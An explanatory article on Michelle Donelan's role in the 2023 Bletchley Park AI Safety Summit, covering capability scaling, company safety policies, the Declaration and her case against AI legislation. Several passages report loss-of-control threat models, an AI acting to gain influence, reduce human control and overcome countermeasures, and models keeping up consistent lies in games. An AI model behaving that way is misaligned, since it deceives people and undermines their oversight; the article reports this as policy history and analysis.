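# Michelle Donelan and the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

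## Who was Michelle Donelan, and how did her department prepare for the summit?

Michelle Donelan is a British former Conservative politician who ran the country's science and technology ministry when the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had created the ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), on 7 February 2023 and made Donelan its first Secretary of State. Chloe Smith stood in for her while she was on leave from 28 April to 20 July 2023. Donelan stayed in office until the Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election. A later government dissolved DSIT in July 2026.

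Two founding decisions came during Donelan's leave. On 7 June, during a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host the summit. On 18 June the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair of its expert taskforce on AI, which Donelan had announced in April, days before her leave began, with £100 million of initial funding. Smith also accompanied Sunak when he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). When Donelan returned in late July, she had a little over three months to prepare for the summit.

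### Frontier AI and responsible capability scaling

The summit's subject was "frontier AI". The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, published on 25 September, used the term for general-purpose models that can do many different kinds of task at least as well as the best models of the day. A model that counts as frontier AI one year can therefore fall short of the definition the next. In autumn 2023 the term mainly meant the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Officials also left room for a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities, but they focused on the general models.

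Developers of such models often cannot tell before training what a new one will be able to do. Responsible capability scaling is a way to plan for this. Before building a stronger model, a developer writes down which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results would count as crossing a threshold, and which safeguards each threshold requires. If a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses training or delays release until they are.

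In an invented example, a model crosses a company's threshold if, in a trial, it helps people with no hacking experience break into a copy of an office network. The matching safeguards are to keep the model on the company's own servers, monitor for and block requests for such help, and protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from thieves who could copy and run them. If the model crosses the threshold in March and the monitoring will not work until June, the company delays the release until June.

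DSIT put the idea first in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023. Officials wanted thresholds precise enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. They suggested setting some thresholds low, so that developers would act well before a model approached the most worrying one. They advised starting with small, reversible releases, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. They admitted that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk, and told developers to use other evidence as well, such as expert forecasts.

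Donelan told the House of Commons on 9 November that she often described capability scaling as "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers"; the transcript is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). The comparison covers the warning but leaves out the promise to stop that developers also make when they adopt the scheme.

### Who did what

Sunak did not leave the preparations to DSIT alone. He had two personal representatives for the summit: Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser. The UK government described the division of work in a news story of 4 September. Donelan was opening formal engagement that week, after a roundtable with civil society groups the week before. Clifford and Black were beginning talks with other countries and with some of the frontier AI companies. The government also published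 five objectives that day:

1. a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of why they call for action;
2. a process for continued international work on frontier AI safety;
3. suitable safety measures for individual companies and other organisations to take;
4. areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate models and new standards;
5. a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

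The Prime Minister's representatives handled most of the diplomacy, while Donelan's department handled the consultation and the papers. These roles overlapped somewhat, as Donelan also met outside parties herself and asked companies to publish their safety policies.

For the consultation, DSIT partnered with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade association techUK, each of which held an official event in October. The British Academy described its event, on 12 October, as a private roundtable on AI for the public good. The Royal Society held its event on 25 October, a week before the summit, which left little time to change the programme in response. The public could ask Clifford questions on X on 2 October and Donelan on LinkedIn on 16 October.

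### From taskforce to institute

The taskforce was the oldest of the department's preparations and the one that changed most. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic, a small expert team with money and direct access to ministers, and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In her speech at Guildhall in the City of London on 30 October, Donelan named some of its advisers, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who founded modern AI, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The taskforce had also formed partnerships with technical groups such as ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

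On 26 October Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new types of AI. Four days later, at Guildhall, Donelan credited him with the decision. The institute was the taskforce, renamed and given a longer life. When asked in the Commons on 9 November how soon it would exist, she said that in effect it already did, and that the team had begun testing models. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

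Labour supported the institute but questioned converting the taskforce into it. Matt Rodda, who spoke for the party that day, pointed out that the taskforce had also had the job of finding uses for AI in public services. The institute was taking all of the taskforce's expertise but not that job, and he asked who in the department would do it now. Donelan cited money already announced, £100 million for AI in health and more than £2 million to cut teachers' paperwork, and promised to work with the Cabinet Office, but she did not name a team. She gave a more definite answer when he asked about the computing power the institute would need for its tests, citing £300 million for research computers in Cambridge and Bristol, the first of them due to start that year.

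### The October paper on risk

On 25 October, DSIT published the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper on capabilities and risks. Eight outside experts commented on it, ranging from Bengio and Paul Christiano, who take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously, to Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of inflated claims about the technology. The paper did not represent government policy, and the reviewers did not endorse it.

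In the paper, the UK government grouped the risks under three headings. Societal harms covered large amounts of false content, disruption to jobs, and bias that models learn from their training data. Misuse covered helping people mount cyberattacks, spread disinformation, or make biological and chemical weapons. The officials judged that existing systems still had a limited effect on making such weapons, and noted that studies had not yet checked whether a model adds anything to an ordinary web search.

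Loss of control was the most disputed topic in the paper, which describes two ways it might happen. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or an AI system could itself act to gain influence. It would need a disposition to reduce human control, which could come from a malicious user's instructions or from a goal its makers never intended. It would also need the ability to overcome countermeasures. Officials found early signs of relevant abilities in the models of 2023, such as keeping up a consistent lie in simple games, but none strong enough to pose a significant risk. They reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility.

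A longer annex, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), went further and concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though many experts considered one "highly unlikely". It also warned that many of the people predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for the annex and worked on it between April and September 2023. The work began before Sunak had announced a summit and continued throughout Donelan's leave, but she was back in charge of the department when the annex was published.

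At Guildhall, Donelan said that Britain had become the first country to explain the risks of frontier AI clearly to its citizens. Her claim goes further than the documents support, since they carefully survey a disagreement but leave the central dispute open.

### The company safety policies

Donelan's most distinct contribution before the summit was asking the leading AI companies in September to publish their safety policies. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. DSIT issued its *Emerging processes* paper the same day so that readers could assess the policies against it.

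The paper covers nine areas. Many leading companies had already made commitments in July 2023 on six of them: testing models and attacking them to find weaknesses, sharing information with governments and others, security, a channel for outsiders to report flaws, labels for AI-made content, and research on risk. DSIT added capability scaling, the prevention of misuse, and checks on training data. None of it was compulsory, and officials called the paper a potential menu, leaving the companies to judge what applied to them.

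The press release lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The page that collects the policies, a companion to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also includes Inflection. Inflection joined late, and the two outside assessments published before the summit do not cover it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers and regulation experts, divided the government's paper into 42 practices. They gave each company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it perhaps met and none for each it failed to meet, then converted the totals to percentages.

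| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Little on risk reporting or outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights, monitoring of misuse |

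Only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling, the practice Donelan told the Commons she had been advocating. No company had invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none had properly prepared for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by arranging to withdraw a model quickly. All six companies followed the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, which suggested to the reviewers that the government had worded that practice too loosely.

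The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff believe that smarter-than-human AI is likely to cause human extinction, judged the policies more harshly. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares wrote that none of them were "close to adequate", though he ranked the companies much as the other group had, with Anthropic first and Meta last. His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, noticed that Microsoft never mentioned biological or nuclear risks, and that Meta, which favours releasing model weights openly, disputed the government's brief at several points. Gray thought OpenAI's plan to work out how to control superhuman AI within four years was "wildly unrealistic", but gave the company credit for making a prediction that could be proved wrong.

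Soares considered most of the government's requests reasonable, but he found no independent assessment of risk among them. Such an assessment matters because a company's conduct may differ from its written policy. The percentages above have the same limit, since they compare one set of documents with another. Donelan told the Commons that publication had ensured "transparency and a race to the top". Publication did bring transparency, as outsiders could rank the companies and identify gaps in their policies within days. But a race to the top would have required the companies to close those gaps, and the government could only try to persuade them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues concluded that regulation was necessary.

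### The dispute over the guest list

The government limited the summit to around 100 participants and chose a narrow agenda to match. In its September introduction, it named two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and job losses to other forums. Most complaints about who was missing followed from the limited numbers and narrow agenda, but the complaint about China was a separate matter.

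Foreign Secretary James Cleverly confirmed China's invitation in September. According to HuffPost UK, he argued that Britain could not keep the public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the field. The former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith had already said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) cites her letter as a sign of opposition within his party. The Independent quoted her as arguing that no reasonable person expected China to keep to what it agreed at such a meeting.

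Several people spoke for the government about China's invitation before Donelan did. In an article quoted by PoliticsHome, Clifford wrote that the conversation had to include countries "with whom we have profound differences". Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI in Donelan's department, said in City AM's *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for "safety of species"* that the talks would cover only safety, and that Britain would share advances in the technology only with its allies. The Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, announced China's acceptance on 26 October, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

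A week after the summit, Donelan gave the Commons her own defence of inviting China. She said that China ranked second in the world in AI and that no serious discussion could leave it out. Sceptics had predicted that China would neither attend nor sign anything, but it attended and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. That was a fair answer to those sceptics, but Truss's prediction was about whether China would keep its word, which could not be known eight days after it signed.

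Civil society groups objected to the choice of participants. More than 100 organisations signed an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, which the campaign group Connected by Data organised with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. In Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), the signatories complained that the event was closed, dwelt on speculative dangers and marginalised the workers and communities AI was already affecting. A statement in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* gave hiring and firing as examples of decisions in which AI already played a part. Ministers could cite the roundtables and the four October events, and in a written statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November the government described gathering views from hundreds of people and organisations. Such consultation does not meet the objection, because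 the signatories were asking for seats at the summit and a wider agenda.

Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, made the same complaint on behalf of writers, musicians and other creative workers. He said they had been offered a side meeting that the technology platforms were not even attending. Donelan did not respond to the point about the platforms, but said that a two-day meeting on frontier AI could not include everyone and that she and other ministers had attended roundtables with the creative industries beforehand. Her department was working on a code of practice between the creative and AI sectors.

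Members of the Scottish National Party asked why the government had excluded the devolved administrations, which run many domestic services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Richard Thomson, who asked first, pointed to the legal, ethical and technical work on AI under way across the UK. Donelan replied that she had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts days before the summit, that AI was "not a devolved matter", and that the UK government had represented the people of Scotland. Her answer addressed who holds legal power over AI, and she repeated it when Thomson's colleague Deidre Brock said she did not accept it.

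## What did she do during the two days at Bletchley Park?

Donelan opened the summit on Wednesday 1 November 2023 and chaired one of that day's eight roundtables. On Thursday she led talks among ministers while Sunak held a smaller meeting with allied governments and AI companies. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the number of participants over the two days as about 150, more than the government had planned for.

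### The first day

The UK government published the summit programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 16 October. After an opening session for everyone, delegates would split into groups to discuss four kinds of risk: misuse, unpredictable jumps in what models can do, loss of control, and harm from the spread of AI through society. Four more groups would then discuss what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The last item on the programme was a panel on AI in education.

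In her opening address, published as *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan told delegates that people still disagreed about whether the risks would materialise, and asked them to move the discussion from speculation towards evidence. She announced that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France another in a year. A week later, her department described the Korean event to the UK Parliament as a "mini virtual" summit that Korea would co-host.

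Donelan and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, were the only two of the eight chairs who represented Britain. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, led the discussion of misuse, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the one on unpredictable advances, and Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore, led the one on loss of control. Donelan led the opening of the first day but not most of the discussion, although techUK described her as having led the day.

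Some of the first day's roundtable groups reached conclusions that no British minister was proposing at the time. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which includes summaries of the roundtables, reports that Teo's group thought it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier AI development while safety research continued. The group on society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, called the risks of existing frontier AI an existential threat to democracy and human rights.

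Researchers from DSIT's own Frontier AI Taskforce supplied some of the evidence, opening the sessions with demonstrations. One showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested that the person asking was working class. Clifford described this demonstration to MPs on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Emran Mian, the DSIT official who appeared beside him, acknowledged that much of the taskforce's work had not yet been peer reviewed.

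The programme also listed closing remarks by the Secretary of State. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, Donelan spoke at the end of the day in a livestream where the chairs reported on their roundtables. It is unclear whether she gave a separate closing speech.

### Her roundtable on capability scaling

Donelan's group discussed how developers should scale capability responsibly, a subject she had been pressing companies about since September. The organisers kept reporters out, and the published summary does not attribute views to individuals. The government issued the summary as chair of the summit and stated that it was not UK policy.

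The participants did not settle how far developers should go on making models more capable, or whether further scaling was inevitable, but they agreed that everyone had to be prepared for the risks. They credited the companies with significant progress on their safety policies, but wanted them developed further and in place "in months, not years". According to the UK government summary, company policies were "just the baseline", and governments still needed to set standards and regulate. That went further than the policy of Donelan's own government, which had no AI bill planned.

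The group's most practical conclusion was that trusted outside bodies, such as the new British and American AI safety institutes, should provide benchmarks, because a company that writes its own test can choose one that its model will pass. Benchmarks are standard tests used to compare models. Donelan highlighted the group's conclusion when she reported back on the livestream.

The group also asked developers to build in security from the design stage, cooperate in safety research and share data on how people use their systems. It expected capable AI to become widespread, and concluded that society would need protections besides careful developers.

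Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, was blunter about the day's closed discussions. She told Computer Weekly that the companies' presentations of their policies sounded very nice but were like schoolchildren marking their own homework. She left believing that governments should regulate as fast as they could. She was describing the roundtables in general, but her complaint points to a weakness in the conclusions of Donelan's group. The timescale of "months, not years" had no date attached, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies had met it.

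### The Bletchley Declaration

None of the roundtables, including Donelan's, could have shaped the Bletchley Declaration, although it is often credited to them. In her opening address, before the roundtables began, Donelan told delegates that they had done the work of agreeing the Declaration "in advance of arriving", and that it had come out that morning. Officials may have encouraged the mistake by writing in the government's summary of the summit that the countries agreed to the Declaration on 1 November.

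The drafting had taken place in October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that a version dated 16 October went to the invited governments and that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. Sunak's advisers travelled to China, the EU and the United States to work on it, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. Clifford, one of them, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that the Chinese were more willing to talk than the British team had expected.

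DSIT officials also played a large part in this work, and Clifford praised them for it when he spoke to the committee. Mian told the same hearing that Donelan and Sunak had both given the summit a massive amount of time. None of these accounts describes Donelan negotiating the wording herself.

Comparing the October draft with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows what changed in the last two weeks.

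| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Source of possible catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Systems that need the most care | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

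The second change matters most. The draft described an AI system that might itself try to gain power. The final text instead describes a mismatch between what a system does and what people intend, which someone who doubts the first idea could still accept. It kept the warning of "catastrophic" harm. Clifford would not discuss the negotiations in detail, but he told MPs that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious. He also said countries remained divided over open models, which anyone can download and alter, and over whether bias and economic harm count as safety issues.

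The signatories committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to developing their own policies to deal with them, which could differ according to national circumstances and law. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They declared that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing, and encouraged these developers to be open about their plans.

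The Declaration contains no risk thresholds or compulsory tests, and it assigns nobody to check what the signatories do. It does not mention military uses of AI. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear five times in total, including in the passage where countries resolve to act on the risks of frontier AI. Clifford told the committee that the Declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

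The technology news site UKTN (2023) described the Declaration as a symbolic first step, but considered getting both the United States and China to sign a notable achievement. The Independent reported that Donelan called the signatures of the US, the EU and China a "massive deal". That is a reasonable claim about who signed, and most of the Declaration's value lay in its list of signatories. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the organisers had always expected only a "thin" agreement from the part of the summit that included everyone. He thought it was worth having in writing because China felt behind in AI at the time and might be less willing to talk once it had caught up. New Zealand joined the original signatories in October 2024.

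### The ministers' talks on the second day

On the Thursday, Donelan chaired the part of the summit that remained open to all 28 countries. China's minister took part in her talks, as Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, contrary to a report by the news site Rappler that China was absent that day. Donelan also separately met Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, according to the caption of an official photograph.

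Donelan led two sessions on the second day, according to the UK government's published summaries, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Both were titled "Creating actions and next steps for future collaboration". She co-chaired one, on the benefits of AI, with Foreign Secretary James Cleverly. Participants cited AI's uses in detecting fraud, translating languages and diagnosing cancer, and called on countries to learn from one another. The summary lists no specific next steps, despite the session's title. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden chaired a third session, on priorities up to 2028.

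In the session Donelan chaired alone, ministers discussed elections and the State of the Science report. Some worried about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) because many countries were due to vote the following year. The group concluded that AI made disinformation easier to produce and more convincing, and that governments and industry would have to respond together, but it did not specify what they should do.

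The report was the main product of the ministers' talks. Britain had proposed it before the summit, and Milligan and Deutsch described the plan in October as an annual review by a panel of academics. At Bletchley the countries agreed to support a first report, due before the next summit. DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it and provided the staff. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the report's writers would summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI without making policy recommendations. An advisory panel would include representatives of the countries at the summit. Mexico is listed as a supporter of the report but is not on the list for the Declaration.

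Clifford compared the project, with some reservations, to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He told MPs that Britain had asked governments to nominate people without large commercial interests, and he expected most of them to be academics. Aaron Bell, a Conservative on the committee, asked whether a report that 28 countries had to agree on would be out of date immediately. Clifford replied that this was why the next summit would be after six months instead of a year. The report would then appear just before the next generation of models, which he expected in the summer of 2024.

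### The statement on safety testing

Sunak's meeting, held in parallel with Donelan's talks, produced the summit's other main text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, along with the European Union. The companies taking part were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

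China did not attend this meeting because Britain had not invited it. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always meant to limit the session to countries with similar values and a history of working together on security. He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so the two groups had little reason to share a testing scheme. Bell pointed out that this could change.

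The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role" in making sure outsiders evaluate models before and after deployment. They planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own ability to run such tests, and to share results with other countries where it was safe. Developers remained responsible for designing and running their own safety tests.

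Governments accepted this role for models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so the statement gave Britain's AI Safety Institute no right to test their models without the companies' consent. In a press release, the UK government (2023) nevertheless described the outcome as a move away from leaving only the companies to judge whether a model is safe.

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken on 13 December, Donelan called the result a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" and said the companies had voluntarily signed up to allow such tests. In April 2024, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), she told the Commons that the institute was testing models before and after deployment "in line with the agreement we made at Bletchley Park". Officials used a stronger term in the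 summary of the whole summit, writing that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next models before release.

Her description is right about the timing of the tests and the new role for governments, but the statement does not contain the phrase "state-led testing" or any promise by a company to hand over a model before release. Clifford told MPs that they would find an agreement to provide access in the text, but it contains no such wording. The UK government summary comes closer, recording that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. In practice, access depended on separate deals. Three leading developers had already agreed in the summer to let the taskforce test their models, and officials were still negotiating the detailed terms.

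The arrangement was also voluntary. Clifford acknowledged to the committee that in theory a company could "walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed the companies had all joined in good faith. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, told PoliticsHome that a government would have to act if a test found something dangerous, but "the mechanism for acting has not been determined".

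Participants at the summit had discussed some possible answers. One was to presume that all models, or those above a certain level of ability, are dangerous until their developers prove them safe. Another was to let governments test models early in training. Several people also suggested that the voluntary commitments would eventually need the force of law. The countries left all these ideas for the summits in South Korea and France.

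## What did she say about the risks of frontier AI, and why did she not legislate?

Donelan argued that frontier AI was dangerous enough for governments to act at once, but that a new law was the wrong way to start. Her main critics in Parliament agreed that the danger called for immediate action, and argued that this was a reason to legislate. The policy was also Sunak's. He had said in October 2023 that Britain would not "rush to regulate", but Donelan had to defend the policy to MPs.

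### Her view of the risks

In her opening address at Bletchley, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that set off the space race. She said that progress had come as a surprise and that investment was now speeding up. She named the four groups of risk that delegates would discuss that morning, including misuse and loss of control. She also warned that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands.

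She presented some of these risks as more certain than others. Two days earlier, in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, given at a series of public events held alongside the summit, Donelan had said that some risks were already causing harm, while it was uncertain "if, how, or when" others would materialise. Whatever people thought about that, she said, the greatest risk was to do nothing. This familiar argument for precaution supports doing something about an unproven danger but leaves open how much to do. Someone who wanted compulsory licences for AI developers could argue from the same premise.

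Donelan's historical examples favoured her critics, because both involved binding rules. At Guildhall, she compared AI to the motor car, which caused accidents and led people to create seatbelts and rules of the road. British law requires drivers to wear seatbelts. At Bletchley, she praised the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by changing how private companies behaved. The Protocol is a treaty with binding limits on the production of harmful chemicals.

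By December she was describing the risks more calmly. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that people could already fake pictures with Photoshop, and that AI would make fakes more convincing and easier to produce at home. She added that AI in general amplified existing risks. That is a fair description of fraud or disinformation, but not of loss of control, since no earlier technology could have sought influence for itself. The difference matters for regulation because bodies that already deal with a familiar harm may need only more staff and better advice, while a new kind of harm may fall outside every existing body's remit.

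### The frontier, the other 99.9% and open models

At Guildhall, Donelan divided the industry into the 0.1% at the frontier and the remaining 99.9%, whose work carried much less risk. She said that a single system for all of them would fail, but that making the frontier safer would increase public confidence in the whole sector.

Treating frontier companies separately helped Donelan answer a suspicion, raised in December by the committee's chair, Greg Clark, that large companies sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. Donelan said that she had heard this concern early in her time in office, and that the safety measures were meant for companies at the very frontier and would not stop others from getting there. But this approach also weakened her case against a law, because if only a few companies posed the most serious risks, Parliament could write a law that applied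 only to them.

Clark also asked about open models, which some large companies considered dangerous and others thought essential to competition. Donelan found the debate too binary. She agreed with a representative of Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, that the concern should be what a model can do, so she might worry little about an open model with modest abilities but more about a more dangerous one. She added that openness could help innovation and prevent a few companies from holding all the power.

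This is a sensible principle, but it depends on someone measuring a model's abilities before release. Donelan did not say who would do this or what would happen if the results were bad. She called open models a new area of policy in every country and said the government needed to think about it further.

### The case for waiting

Donelan was defending a policy set out in March 2023 in the AI White Paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government left AI to existing regulators, who would apply five shared principles in their own fields, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge decisions and obtain redress. It aimed to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. In her foreword, Donelan explained that a chatbot summarising an article poses very different risks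 from the same chatbot giving medical advice.

The principles had no legal force at first. After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. Ministers would drop that plan if monitoring showed that the principles were working without a legal duty.

The King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's bills for the next session, included no AI bill. Donelan explained why to the Commons on 9 November and to Clark's committee on 13 December. Her argument had five steps:

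1. The next generation of frontier models would appear within six months.
2. Passing a law in Britain takes about a year, so a law would come too late for those models.
3. No country fully understood the risks, and a hasty law could impose the wrong solutions and stifle innovation.
4. Voluntary testing could begin at once, because the government already had a team able to do it.
5. Testing and the State of the Science report would help ministers work out what a law should contain.

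Donelan told the committee that every country would eventually have to legislate, and that the question was when. She contrasted Britain with the European Union, whose officials had told her that their new AI Office would need two to three years to become fully functional. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative on the committee, agreed with her and said that people kept demanding legislation without explaining what they wanted it to do.

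The first two steps show only that a bill could not have covered the models expected in the spring of 2024. Other models would follow, and a bill introduced that November might have become law by the end of 2024. The fourth step is no reason to delay either, since the government could have run voluntary tests while Parliament debated.

That leaves ignorance of the risks as her main argument. It was a good argument against detailed rules, because the science of testing was young and a law that specified tests might soon have been out of date. But it was a poor one against a simple power to make developers hand over their models for testing, since that would have helped the government learn about the risks she said it needed to understand.

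### The questions from Rodda and Clark

Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour on 9 November, asked how the government would make a new company with advanced models join the voluntary scheme, and what would happen if an existing member stopped cooperating. He also pointed out that the King's Speech had even included a bill on pedicabs in London. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Donelan replied that Britain already had several regulators working with AI, that the agreement on testing was "monumental", and that there was no time to wait for a law. She did not say what would happen if a company refused.

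Clark's challenge was more awkward for her because he quoted her own White Paper. In the Commons he warned that other countries might set the rules first if Britain kept waiting. In December he asked how it would stifle innovation to pass a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's principles.

Donelan first answered that regulators already had to follow the law, and that the principles were meant to make their work more consistent. When Clark repeated the question, she said it would be "very peculiar" to pass a one-clause bill on that aspect of AI alone. She added that the White Paper had not promised to introduce the duty during that Parliament or on its own.

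None of this explained how the clause would stifle innovation. It would have placed a duty on regulators, not companies, and the White Paper had said that regulators would remain free to use their judgement. Donelan's point about a one-clause bill was reasonable, since governments have limited time in Parliament and may prefer one broad bill to several small ones, but it was a reason to pass a larger law. When Clark suggested that she must be planning one, she said the government had decided neither its contents nor its timing.

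Donelan would have done better to reply that the White Paper had made the duty conditional on how well the principles worked without it, and that nine months was a short trial. But this would have invited questions about how the principles were being monitored. The committee had already asked for an analysis of gaps in regulators' powers, and Donelan said her department had not done one as formally as Clark wanted. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, said officials were going through the regulators systematically. She suggested that most already had the legal powers they needed and mainly lacked guidance.

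Donelan trusted the companies more than her critics did. The companies had published their safety policies when she asked, and she wanted all of them to adopt responsible capability scaling "as a minimum". Her smoke alarm comparison fits poorly with a voluntary scheme, because the law requires landlords in England to install smoke alarms.

### The response of February 2024

On 6 February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its formal reply to the White Paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), with a foreword by Donelan. The reply kept to the existing policy. It announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills and asked some of them to publish their plans by 30 April. It said the government would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". Computer Weekly reported that the technology industry welcomed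 the approach.

Yet officials also made a case for binding rules, with a hypothetical example of where existing law might fail. In it, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company that built it on a powerful foreign model trained on biased hiring data. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim. Under existing law, the accountancy firm would usually be held responsible, and sometimes the company that sold the tool, but the developer of the underlying model might never be, despite being in a better position to prevent the problem.

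A general-purpose model can cause problems in many sectors without falling within any one regulator's remit. Officials wrote that many existing laws and regulatory remits might not deal effectively with the risks these models pose. Eight weeks earlier, Munby had given MPs a more reassuring account of regulators' powers.

They proposed placing duties on the small number of companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. The law would identify these models by the computing power used to train them and by their results on tests of dangerous abilities. The government could adjust both thresholds as the technology advanced. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks in specified ways, or act to prevent misuse and bias.

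Officials also acknowledged that voluntary commitments had limits. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable models, and their commercial interests might not match the public good. A voluntary system would also become much harder to run if many more companies began building such models. Rodda had made a similar point about new companies three months earlier.

The response did not say what would make the government act. Officials expected countries to want binding rules if AI kept advancing rapidly and voluntary measures proved too weak for the risk, but they did not define "too weak". Donelan was asking developers to decide in advance which test results would make them stop, but her department set no equivalent threshold for abandoning voluntary measures.

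### How voluntary access worked

In the same response, DSIT reported that leading companies had promised the AI Safety Institute priority access to their systems. But on 28 May 2024, Clark's committee reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Research Professional News reported that the MPs praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but considered its lack of access to future models a major concern.

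The committee urged the next government to name any developer that refused to submit new models to the institute. In a press release carried by Wired-Gov, Clark said that developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit them. The published statement on testing contained no such promise, so it was hard to accuse a company of breaking one. Naming companies was also a modest remedy, but the government had no legal power to make them cooperate.

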